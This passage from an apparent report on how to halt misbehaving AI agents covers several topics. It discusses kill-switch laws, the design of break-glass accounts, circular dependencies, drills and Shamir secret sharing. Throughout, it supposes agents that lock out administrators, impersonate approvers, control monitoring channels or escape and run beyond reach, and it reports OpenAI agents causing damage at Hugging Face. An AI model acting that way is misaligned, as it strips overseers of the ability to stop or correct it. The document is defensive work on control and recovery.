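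The 80% is not the share of all AI emergencies that run unchecked, because a company that quietly stops an agent before it does harm is unlikely to appear in the database. Many of the reported harms, such as a 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver, were also over before anyone could have intervened. Perez does not count withdrawing a system after a completed harm as a stop, but this rule is hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child.

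Using language models to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. This measure corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, but it tends to look low when most cases fall into one category. Agreement also does not prove that the models were right. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they agreed and changed the classification of five.

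The split between legal and technical gaps is the least reliable result. Perez decided in advance to class deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand. A reader who sees that as a technical problem would class many of the 506 cases as technical gaps. The broad finding that people and institutions stop more systems than built-in switches do is more reliable, at least for incidents that become public.

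### What the law allows

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. Only three, those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. None of the forty fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. The table compares those three laws with the two American measures at the centre of the current dispute.

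| Measure | Who may order or carry out a stop | Ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The organisation using the system | Reason to think the system poses a risk | Enacted, but duties postponed |
| South Korea's informatisation law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers; government agencies when necessary | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
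| US export-control order of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | National security, with no published standard | Lifted in stages by 1 July |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident of a kind defined in the bill | Not enacted |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of systems classed as high-risk to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. No public authority may use the stop function itself, though regulators can force a system off the market. The Act does not specify who within an organisation may order a halt or on what evidence. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and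 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a power meant for another purpose to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

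The order therefore affected far more people than it named. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that British users lost the models without warning. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

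The AI Kill Switch Act would provide part of a framework for declaring an emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular kind of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after an incident of a kind the bill defines. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

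The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Congress had not passed it by early October. On 20 September, The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described it as stalled. Two days earlier, California's governor, who had vetoed S.B. 1047, ordered a panel of experts to study a kill switch for advanced AI. The news article *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* reports that some Republican senators still oppose kill-switch bills, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has said society might eventually want rules on the subject.

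### Company, government or court

The argument for leaving the power to declare an emergency with companies is that they can act faster and know their own systems better. A company can see its own logs and reach its own machines. Hugging Face, for example, shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use a law like the Kill Switch Act to solve such problems immediately. He also fears that under such a law companies would do only the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

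But a company does not bear the whole loss. OpenAI's agents, for example, did much of their damage at Hugging Face. If only $2 million of the $20 million loss would fall on the company, a stop costing $200,000 is worthwhile for the company only if the chance that the alarm is real is above 10%, although for everyone together it is worthwhile above 1%. Perez adds that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft do not require them to build a way to halt a running model.

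A government can consider losses to people outside the company and overrule a company that will not stop. It can also act on several companies at once. This may be necessary because the program that drives an agent can switch to another company's model if it loses the first, as Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, points out. The grounding of the 737 MAX suggests that a regulator with expertise and a clear legal power can act on preliminary evidence.

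One objection to letting officials declare an emergency is that they may lack the expertise to recognise one and the means to respond. The June order had broad effects and little explanation, and even the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX after its Chinese and European counterparts did. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly enough. They might not know where it was running, and in two recent events backup generators or batteries kept data centres powered after the grid connection failed. The paper criticises current proposals for dwelling on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

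Courts can compel an unwilling company, and they are less likely than a minister to act for political reasons. Colgan and colleagues think that courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if companies do not act voluntarily. A judge can also restrain a government that orders too broad a shutdown, but only to a degree. In 2010 a federal court blocked the drilling moratorium because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect.

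The main objection to relying on courts is that they are slow. Before a court can act, somebody has to notice the harm, gather evidence and bring a case. Perez thinks courts and government agencies are least equipped to deal with catastrophes that unfold faster than they can act. Courts are better suited to reviewing a stop soon after it happens than to ordering one in the first hour.

The company therefore has to make the first decision, whatever the law eventually provides, because nobody else is likely to act within OpenAI's 30 minutes. A government power to order a stop is still worth having in case a company refuses, subject to a published standard and prompt court review. Perez would add a legal duty to maintain the means of stopping and a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence. That right may matter more than the power to order a stop, because an official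 who first hears of an agent from the company that runs it has little basis for overruling the company's judgement that the agent is safe.

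## Emergency accounts that work when normal login fails

An engineer may have the authority to stop an agent but be unable to log in. The login service may be down, a badly written rule may reject every administrator, or the agent may have locked them all out. Owners prepare for this with break-glass accounts, named after fire alarms that people reach by breaking glass. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, defines a break-glass mechanism as one that bypasses a system's authorisation rules completely. Such an account would be as useful to an intruder as to the owners, so the main task in building one is to ensure that the owners, and nobody else, can reach it.

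### Building the account

Some of the most detailed public instructions for emergency accounts cover Entra, Microsoft's cloud login service. Microsoft publishes a set, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, adapts in the *Enterprise users* part of its blueprint for cloud systems.

The blueprint calls for two accounts and Microsoft for at least two, in case one key is lost or one safe is out of reach. Neither account should belong to a particular employee, because employees leave and take their phones with them. Microsoft also allows emergency accounts for named administrators, who can then use them from home and can't deny using them. It is harder to tell who used a shared account, so its owners need a record of who opened the safe.

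The accounts should not use federated login, in which one login service relies on another to check who a user is. In many companies, Entra sends employees to the company's own server to log in. If that server fails, they cannot log in, and an intruder who controls it can log in as anyone. Emergency accounts therefore exist only in Entra, with addresses ending in "onmicrosoft.com", and are not copied from the company's own directory. Microsoft also advises that emergency access to the company's own servers should not depend on the cloud.

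Each emergency account holds the Global Administrator role permanently. Ordinary administrators often have to request activation of their rights before using them, but the activation service may also have failed.

Microsoft recommends logging in to emergency accounts with a passkey, or with a certificate if the company already issues them. A passkey is a secret, stored here on a small hardware device, that signs a new challenge at every login. The secret never leaves the device and is useless on a fake login page. The login method should differ from the one administrators use every day, so that one fault doesn't disable both. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, adds that passkeys and certificates can work offline, while text messages fail when the phone carrier has an outage.

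The published advice conflicts on whether these accounts need a second proof of identity. ASD exempts them from multi-factor authentication because the second device may be missing in an emergency, although its list of minimum requirements exempts at least one account and its configuration table exempts both. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also advises exempting at least one. According to Practical 365, this was once the standard recommendation, but Microsoft's multi-factor requirement now covers emergency accounts. Microsoft's Entra instructions follow the newer rule, which a passkey satisfies. An organisation that set up its accounts on the older advice may find in a crisis that the password in its safe is no longer enough. New Zealand's manual, from its signals intelligence agency GCSB, sensibly avoids the conflict by exempting the accounts from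 the organisation's multi-factor policy but still requiring a second factor, managed outside that policy.

The accounts also need exemptions from Conditional Access, Entra's rules about when to allow a login. A typical rule allows logins only from computers that the company's management service has approved. If that service breaks, the rule locks out everyone, including the people trying to fix the service. ASD's *Break glass account setup* puts both accounts in the groups excluded from these rules.

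Routine account cleanup can disable emergency (break-glass) accounts, a risk that is easier to overlook. ASD tells organisations to disable any account unused for more than 45 days. An emergency account used only for a test every 90 days would be disabled about half the time, so ASD's recommended script skips emergency accounts. Their passwords don't expire either.

ASD recommends writing the account details on paper in two or three parts and storing the parts in fireproof safes in different places. Splitting the details also prevents one holder from using them alone. A hardware key can't be split this way, so Microsoft's version relies on separate safes and a short list of people who may open them. Practical 365 warns against keeping the credentials in the password vault that staff use every day. Microsoft also requires a designated secure computer for using the accounts, since a passkey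 is little help on a laptop that an intruder controls.

Every login to an emergency account raises an alarm. Microsoft's sample alarm can email and text other administrators. A review then establishes whether the login was a drill, an emergency or misuse, and what the person did. Barrett and colleagues note that the person's actions can be hard to establish, because a log may show that somebody opened an administrator's session but not what they did in it. They suggest that a team review the past week's break-glass uses at its weekly meeting, where colleagues can tell whether somebody needed the files they opened. Frequent use usually means that the normal tools lack something people need.

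### Finding circular dependencies

A circular dependency exists when repairing a system requires something only that system provides. O'Reilly's *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, another chapter of the Google book, describes one that Google found on 27 September 2012.

Google told thousands of employees that the wifi password on its commuter buses had changed. They all went to look it up in an internal password manager built for a small group of system administrators, and both the password manager and its backup failed. The on-call engineer, in New York, had never dealt with a failure of this service, which had run for five years without one. Restarting it required a smart card, which Google kept in safes in several offices, but not in New York. A colleague in Australia went to fetch one but could not open the safe, because the combination was in the password manager.

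A colleague in California had memorised the combination to another safe and got a card out, but the service rejected it. The Australians then spent an hour drilling open their own safe, and the service rejected their card too. After another hour, the team realised that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was in the right way round. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

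The password manager depended on the smart card, the card on the safe, the safe on the combination, and the combination on the password manager. Anyone who had written these four items down in order would have seen the circle. Owners can check any emergency route the same way. They list everything a responder needs, write beside each item what supplies it, and then trace what each supplier depends on. They cross out whatever comes from the compromised system. If any necessary item is left without a supplier, the route won't work.

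| What the responder needs | How the compromised system may supply it | A replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Remote access that checks the company login | A mobile connection from an outside carrier |
| Name lookup | The company's own name servers | Addresses on paper |
| Door access | Badge readers that consult the staff directory | A metal key, or a guard with a printed list |
| Password store | A password manager behind the company login | A hardware key in a safe, with the combination kept elsewhere |
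| Phone | Office telephones on the company network | Mobile phones, with the numbers on paper |
| Computer | A laptop that the company manages remotely | A clean computer kept for emergencies |
| Instructions | An internal website | A printed copy |
| Alarm | Monitoring inside the same cloud account | A copy of every alert to an outside service |

In an outage, the owners lose only what has stopped working, but in a compromise they must also stop relying on anything an intruder could interfere with or observe. A name server that gives no answer delays the responder, but one that gives a false answer may send the responder's login to a machine the intruder controls.

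Each replacement needs the same scrutiny. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, notes that telephone conference lines, the traditional fallback, increasingly run over the internet. Microsoft asks that any device needed for login have two network paths with no common cause of failure, such as a building's wifi and a mobile carrier. Some systems ultimately depend on a supplier that the owners can't replace. If Entra itself is down, no emergency account for Entra will work, and the company has to wait for Microsoft.

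### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Facebook did have an out-of-band network, but lost it along with everything else in the outage of 4 October 2021. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that engineers doing routine maintenance had run a command meant to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. A checking tool should have blocked it but had a bug. Communications of the ACM quotes Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert emeritus of IBM's cloud division, who found it alarming that the whole network could depend on one such tool.

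A safety feature then made things worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate its web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use, were set to stop advertising their own location whenever they could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that their connection was faulty. When the backbone went down, they all stopped advertising at once. The servers still worked, but other computers could not find them, and many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate stopped working.

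Facebook therefore sent people to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to alter even with physical access, so activating the secure access procedures took extra time. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees' digital badges had stopped opening office doors, a detail missing from Facebook's account.

Facebook does not explain why its out-of-band network failed. It may have shared a cable, a name server or a login check with the main one. A channel described as "out-of-band" may still depend on the main network, and owners can find out only by tracing what it uses or by switching off the main network and trying the channel.

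Facebook defended its strict physical security, arguing that better daily protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That seems right for an accident, but it is harder to justify when an AI agent is active inside the network, because any delay in reaching the equipment gives the agent more time. An owner can reduce this conflict between security and speed by preparing the entry procedure in advance, with a named person at each site already authorised to open the room and change the equipment.

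Joyner and colleagues describe Google's approach to recovery, which uses self-contained racks of essential services in different parts of the world. In a global failure, some responders should still be able to reach a nearby rack, repair what they can from there and work outwards. However, groups that cannot communicate with one another may make conflicting repairs.

### Standing or temporary rights

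The break-glass account Microsoft describes always has full administrator rights, even while its key is in a safe. Critics would rather create those rights only when somebody needs them. In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) propose emergency accounts that can only be used to request access, so an intruder who stole the credential could do no more than submit a request. Several people must approve the request, software grants the rights for a short fixed period and then withdraws them, and the security team gets an immediate alert.

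The paper's evidence is weaker than its design. It attributes a break-in at Microsoft to an account with "exactly this type of elevated access", but elsewhere describes the same account as an old test account that had gathered privileges over time. The break-in is a good argument against forgotten accounts, but a poor one against an account whose key is kept in a safe and whose every login triggers an alarm. All three authors work for or advise AlienGiraffe AI, and the paper promotes an architecture for temporary access. Still, the underlying worry is sound. Joyner and colleagues, who don't object to emergency access itself, warn that special accounts exempt from revocation attract attackers, and that the theft of one may defeat a company's whole system of revocation.

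Supporters of emergency accounts reply to the critics that the service that approves requests can fail too. Microsoft argues that if an approval chain breaks and no emergency account exists, only Microsoft's support staff can restore access. An attack makes such a failure more likely. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* mentions ransomware attacks in which automation and recovery tools are unavailable, sometimes because defenders have switched them off to protect them. Defenders who switched off an approval service for the same reason would lock themselves out.

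A related problem, which Joyner and colleagues call a "time bomb", is that temporary credentials may expire before the outage ends. If a company issues 24-hour emergency credentials at the same time every day and an outage begins at a random moment, the credentials will have 12 hours left on average, and sometimes only a few minutes. The company has to make them last longer than any outage it expects, which makes them more like standing rights.

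Scott Hesford of the security company BeyondTrust concludes in KBI.Media's *Break Glass Accounts* that emergency accounts are both a requirement and a risk. That is true, but an owner also has to choose a design, and the choice depends mainly on how far the compromise has gone.

When an agent merely misuses permissions that its owners gave it, temporary rights are a better choice than an emergency account. The login and approval services still work, several people see the request, and the extra rights expire afterwards. The exception is an agent that is allowed to approve requests, which some companies may be tempted to permit for convenience.

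An intruder or agent with stolen credentials may be acting as one of the approvers, even when the approval service is running correctly. Approvers should therefore confirm each request over an out-of-band channel. If they cannot do so quickly, or nobody knows which accounts are affected, the standing account is safer, because an intruder on the network cannot copy a hardware key in a locked safe. The owners must still check that nobody has added another login method to that account. The Storm-2949 intruders registered their own device on accounts they had taken over.

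When the intruder can create administrators or forge credentials, temporary rights are of little use, since the intruder can approve, refuse or withdraw them. The value of a standing account then depends on which login service is compromised. If the intruder controls the company's own federation server, a cloud-only account is still sound because it doesn't depend on that server. If the intruder is an administrator of Entra itself, he can delete the emergency account or remove its role, so the owners have to act before he does. Microsoft presents emergency accounts as a means of recovery when the main identity system is compromised, which is too optimistic in this case.

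The remaining option is access to the machines themselves. For a company that runs its own directory, Practical 365 recommends testing the built-in administrator account without the network, at the console of a domain controller (one of the servers that hold the directory). Many companies no longer have a physical domain controller because theirs run in another company's cloud. Some rely instead on a separate recovery password, but that gives access to only one domain controller and no authority over the rest of the domain.

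Barrett and colleagues would restrict the emergency route through Google's network controls to "panic rooms", which have extra physical security and where the system trusts a connection because of its location. They acknowledge the irony that Google normally grants no privileges based on location. A locked room is a particularly good barrier to an AI agent, which can't physically enter it, as long as the lock is not on the network.

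Most organisations will want both temporary rights for ordinary emergencies and a standing account for emergencies that affect the approval service itself.

### Drills

If Google had written down the dependencies, it would have seen that its safe combination was in the wrong place. But someone has to fetch the smart card and use it to learn which way to insert it.

Suppose that logging in with an emergency account takes eight steps. An engineer answers the call, enters the building, opens the safe, finds the key, starts the clean computer, connects it to the network, logs in, and finds that the account still has its rights. If each step is 95% likely to work and the steps are independent, the chance that all eight work is 0.95^8, or about 66%. The process therefore fails about one time in three, even though each step looks reliable. For a 95% chance overall, each step would have to be about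 99.4% reliable.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| Eight steps, each 95% likely to work | 66% |
| The same, with one step made certain | 70% |
| Four steps instead of eight | 81% |
| Two independent routes of eight steps each | 89% |
| Eight steps, each 99% likely to work | 92% |

Perfecting one step helps little. Removing steps or adding a second route helps more, and slightly improving every step, which a drill of the whole route can do, helps most. If both routes use the same network connection, the 89% chance that at least one works falls to about 86%. The steps within one route are rarely independent either. If one power cut would stop several of them, a single route's chance of working is somewhat better than 66%, but the same power cut may well stop the second route too.

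Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days, while Practical 365 recommends two a year. Frequency matters because emergency accounts can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose a change such as a new login rule disables the account about once every two years, and a drill always finds the fault, which is then fixed immediately. The account would be out of order about 6% of the time with drills every 90 days, and about 12% with two drills a year. According to Practical 365, the most common failure in emergency access is lack of testing: companies lock the credentials away and discover in a crisis that the account is disabled or expired.

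Some drills should be held before the next scheduled date. Microsoft recommends one after a change in IT staff, such as a dismissal or a move to another post, or a change to the company's Entra subscriptions. When somebody who could open a safe leaves, the owners should also change its combination and update the list of people who may use the accounts. GCSB also calls for a test whenever the credentials change, including when they are replaced after an emergency.

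A useful drill tests more than logging in. Microsoft's list includes performing an administrator's task, confirming that the alarm goes off, and checking that nobody has attached a personal phone or a password-reset option to the account. Practical 365 recommends that staff retrieve the credentials and log in under simulated outage conditions. Whoever is on call should do the drill, because the expert who designed the route may be unavailable when the company needs it.

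The drill also has to include failures that seem too big to rehearse. Facebook had long run "storm" exercises, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These helped it recover from the 2021 outage, when power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and switching everything back on at once could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its backbone network, so it had not practised regaining access after a lockout.

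Joyner and colleagues recommend a fixed maximum interval between exercises for each responder, with reminders from the team leader. They also want emergency work to resemble normal work as closely as possible, because people under stress fall back on habit. A separate emergency route can still feel familiar if the screens and commands stay the same while the key, the computer and the connection are separate from those used for normal work. Google did something similar by adding an emergency mode to the browser extensions that its staff already used.

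Microsoft advises telling the security-monitoring staff that a drill is under way. This prevents a false emergency, but the drill then tests only whether the alarm reaches them. To find out whether they would act on it, a company could occasionally tell only their manager.

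## Dividing the authority among several people

If one person can take a break-glass key out of the safe and use it alone, they can do damage if they are dishonest, frightened or fooled by an intruder. Owners can guard against this by requiring several people to act together. This requirement suits actions that are hard to undo, such as creating administrators, but not ordering a stop.

### Two consents or one divided key

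In two-person approval, a system already has the power to act but uses it only after two people consent. One administrator submits a request, for example to replace the company's signing key. Another logs in, reads the request and approves it. The system checks that the two accounts belong to different people with the right to approve, then carries out the request.

In secret sharing, the owners split a key into parts, called shares, give one to each holder and destroy the original. The key then does not exist anywhere until enough holders combine their shares. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme if any M of the N holders can rebuild the key and fewer than M cannot.

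The difference matters most when an intruder or agent can create administrators or forge credentials. It can then give both consents itself, but it can't work out a missing share because the network doesn't contain enough information to do so.

Approval is better than secret sharing for daily work. Each approval covers one action and records who agreed to it, and the company can quickly replace an approver. With secret sharing, anyone who copies the rebuilt key can use it for anything it opens. Secret sharing is therefore best kept for credentials of last resort, such as the key to an offline backup.

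### Shamir's scheme by hand

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, because there are 462 possible groups of five and each group must lack the key to a different lock. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys, one for every group of five that leaves him out.

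Shamir's scheme uses geometry instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, but any number of lines pass through a single point. To share a secret among three people so that any two can recover it, the owner draws a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret and gives each person a different point further along the line.

Suppose the secret is 42. The owner picks a random slope, say 13, so the line is 42 + 13x. The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 100 counts as 3.

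| Holder (x) | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 13 | 55 |
| 2 | 42 + 26 | 68 |
| 3 | 42 + 39 | 81 |

The owner then destroys the secret and the slope. When holders 1 and 2 meet, they subtract 55 from 68 to get the slope, 13. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 55 − 13 = 42. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so they halve the difference between 81 and 55 to get the slope, then find the secret the same way.

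A thief who has only holder 1's share knows that the line passes through 55 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 55. If it were 90, the slope would be 62, because 90 + 62 is 152, which is 55 on the 97-hour clock. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all 97 remain equally likely. A faster computer doesn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret. (A real scheme uses a far larger number than 97, so that nobody can simply try every secret on the lock.)

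Without the clock, holder 2 could use a share of 68 to rule out half the possible secrets. In ordinary whole numbers, the share is the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret would have to be even. With the clock, the secret could also be odd. For example, a secret of 1 and a slope of 82 give 165, which counts as 68 because the clock wraps around at 97.

For a threshold of three, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need more complicated curves, but a share is never longer than the secret.

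The owner can also replace the shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 29, the shares become 71, 3 and 32. A thief who stole holder 1's old share last year and steals holder 2's new one today will calculate 10 instead of 42. Shamir recommends changing the shares often so that thieves cannot collect them over time. The holders must destroy their old shares, because any two of those still give 42.

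The basic scheme does not detect a false share. If holder 2 brings 60 instead of 68, by mistake or on purpose, holders 1 and 2 calculate a secret of 50 and discover the error only when the key fails. If all three holders are present, they notice that their points do not lie on one line, but they can't tell from the points alone who is wrong. The three pairs give 50, 42 and 18, and the holders can try each, unless the system locks them out after a few wrong attempts.

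### Choosing how many holders

Suppose the owners can reach each holder in an emergency with probability 0.9, an intruder has obtained each holder's share with probability 0.02, and all these events are independent. With a 2-of-3 scheme, the chance that all three holders are reachable is 0.9³, or 72.9%, and the chance that exactly two are is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The owners therefore get in 97.2% of the time. The same calculation with 0.02 shows that the intruder's chance is about 0.12%.

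| Holders needed | Owners can get in | Intruder can get in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.98% | 0.026% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 0.000006% |

Requiring all three holders keeps intruders out very well but shuts the owners out more than a quarter of the time. A 2-of-3 scheme does better than a single holder on both counts, which neither setting of a two-key lock can do. Adding holders without raising the threshold helps intruders, because there are more shares to steal. Going from 3 of 5 to 3 of 7 more than triples an intruder's chance of getting in.

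Shamir suggests setting the number of holders to one less than twice the threshold, as in 2 of 3 or 3 of 5. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if the owners lose two shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the owners can still rebuild the key but the thief cannot.

The threshold also determines how many people it takes to block an action. In a 3-of-3 scheme, one person can block it by refusing, whereas in a 3-of-5 scheme three must refuse. Shamir shows how to give some people more weight. A company's president, for example, could hold three shares and so be able to act alone. That would be convenient in an emergency, but an intruder would need to compromise only the president, and the 2% risk of a single holder would return.

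The table is also too optimistic, because one cause can affect several holders at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event, such as an airport closure, that keeps every holder away. The owners' chance of gathering three of the five shares falls from 99.1% to 94.2%, and adding more holders can't raise it above 95%. Suppose also that all five holders keep their shares on the same model of device, and that there is a 1% chance an intruder knows a flaw in it. The intruder's chance of getting three shares rises from 0.008% to about 1%, roughly 130 times as much. Five holders with different employers, cities and devices are usually better than ten who are alike.

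### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of people who study codes and ciphers, divided the key needed to decrypt the result of its 2025 election among the three members of its election committee. It used a 3-of-3 arrangement, which required all three parts. On 21 November, the association announced that one member had irretrievably lost a private key through "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (IACR, 2025). The other two had supplied their parts, but nobody could decrypt the result.

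The association declared the election void and ran it again over the following month with the same candidates. It also decided to adopt a 2-of-3 scheme and give the key holders a written procedure.

The society had required all three parts so that no two committee members could secretly decrypt individual votes or determine the outcome, and the 2-of-3 scheme removes that protection. On the table's assumptions, the risk of misuse rises about 150-fold, but only to 0.12%, while the chance of being unable to finish falls from 27% to under 3%. That seems a good trade-off for a scholarly society. If a holder loses a share, the society can also ask its members to vote again, but a company that has locked its only clean backup with a 3-of-3 key has no such remedy.

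### The key to the internet's root zone

The best-documented example of divided authority protects the domain name system, which lets computers find a website from its name. The root zone, at the top of this system, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. A signing key authenticates the root zone, so computers can check that the answers they receive are genuine. IANA, a function of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, uses this key about four times a year at filmed key signing ceremonies.

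IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) uses both approval and secret sharing. The signing key is stored whole inside a hardware security module, which works only after three of seven outsiders have inserted their credentials. None of the seven may be affiliated with ICANN, with PTI (the ICANN affiliate that manages the key) or with Verisign, which prepares the material for signing. Their role resembles approval, since the key already exists. IANA encrypts the backup copies with another key, which it has split by secret sharing among seven people, any five of whom can rebuild it. Under the table's assumptions, requiring five people instead of three slightly reduces availability and makes theft about 4,000 times less likely.

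Mechanical locks enforce some of the rules. RIPE NCC (2020), Europe's internet address registry, describes a secure room that only two designated people, acting together, can open. The room holds two safes, one for the hardware module and one for the outsiders' smart cards, which lie in separate deposit boxes. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), opening a box takes both its owner's key and a guard key kept by the ceremony administrator, who may enter the safe room only with a witness. Both are metal keys, which an intruder on the network cannot forge. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in the public policy because it does not rely on the PIN for security.

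Shares also need checking, because a holder can lose one without noticing. IANA requires everyone who holds a share of the backup key to prove once a year that they still have it. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance a year of losing a share. After ten years without checks, the chance that at least five of the seven shares survive is 42%. If IANA finds and replaces every lost share once a year, the chance that at least five remain at the end of any given year is 99.6%.

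These precautions are meant mainly to prevent secret misuse. Davies (2020), who runs IANA's services, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that IANA is most concerned about undetected access, since it can replace a key that it knows somebody has accessed. But replacement is slow. IANA generated the present key in 2024 and first published it in January 2025. It switched to the key on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN reported that the change had gone to plan, though it was looking into reports of affected systems.

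That change was planned, but an emergency replacement would also take time. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that a computer following the standard automatic procedure must see a new key for 30 days before it accepts it. A company can replace its own signing key much faster, because it controls most of the machines that trust the key. It also needs to act faster, since an agent may need only minutes to misuse a stolen key.

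### Two failures in 2020

In ten years of ceremonies, IANA had solved every problem on the day. Then, on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff in El Segundo, California, could not open a safe to fit a new lock. The existing lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. Nobody could see what had broken, and forcing the safe risked triggering its defences against burglars.

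A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling the safe open, and set off some of its defences. Davies writes that the people waiting worried, among other things, about whether the locksmith could keep going and whether the card holders would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late.

Dividing the authority among seven people did not help, because the materials they needed were all in the same safe. The table gives the number of holders but does not show that they share a safe.

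The delay did no harm because the signatures from the ceremony were not needed until April, about seven weeks later. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) pointed out that the ceremony could also be moved to a duplicate site in Culpeper, Virginia. A company that an agent has locked out will rarely have weeks to spare, so it should keep shares in more than one building and be able to combine them in more than one place.

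The pandemic disrupted plans for the next ceremony, due in April. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the outsiders live all over the world by design, to reduce risk. Davies said that in a travel ban this dispersal became "basically your worst enemy". IANA's design allowed a ceremony without the minimum number of outsiders, but nobody had defined exactly when staff could use that exception.

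Damas, one of the outside representatives, expected that California staff might break into the deposit boxes, perhaps with a locksmith, while everybody else watched. IANA had previously drilled open the boxes of two departing representatives. Someone with a drill can therefore get around a threshold that depends on boxes, although drilling leaves evidence.

IANA instead had four of the seven outsiders send their credentials to four staff members near Los Angeles, who used them while the outsiders watched by video and could object. ICANN's board approved the plan beforehand, and the public could watch the ceremony live. The staff produced signatures to cover nine months instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again before February 2021, and IANA released them three months at a time.

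This was a sensible answer to a hard problem, but for one day employees of a single organisation held more than enough credentials to use the key, and other organisations could check them only by watching. Watching is adequate protection against a rogue employee in a filmed room, where misuse would be noticed, but it is weaker against an AI agent that may control the video link. Companies that let holders hand over their shares in an emergency should decide in advance who may receive them and how many may go to employees of the same organisation.

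Davies's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* also discusses some lasting changes. More sites would make it easier to meet, but each would need guarding and would stand idle for longer between ceremonies, giving intruders more opportunity. Davies also considers a standby key that computers would already trust. IANA would have to store it separately from the main key, so that they could not both be lost in one disaster, and protect the second store well too.

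### False requests

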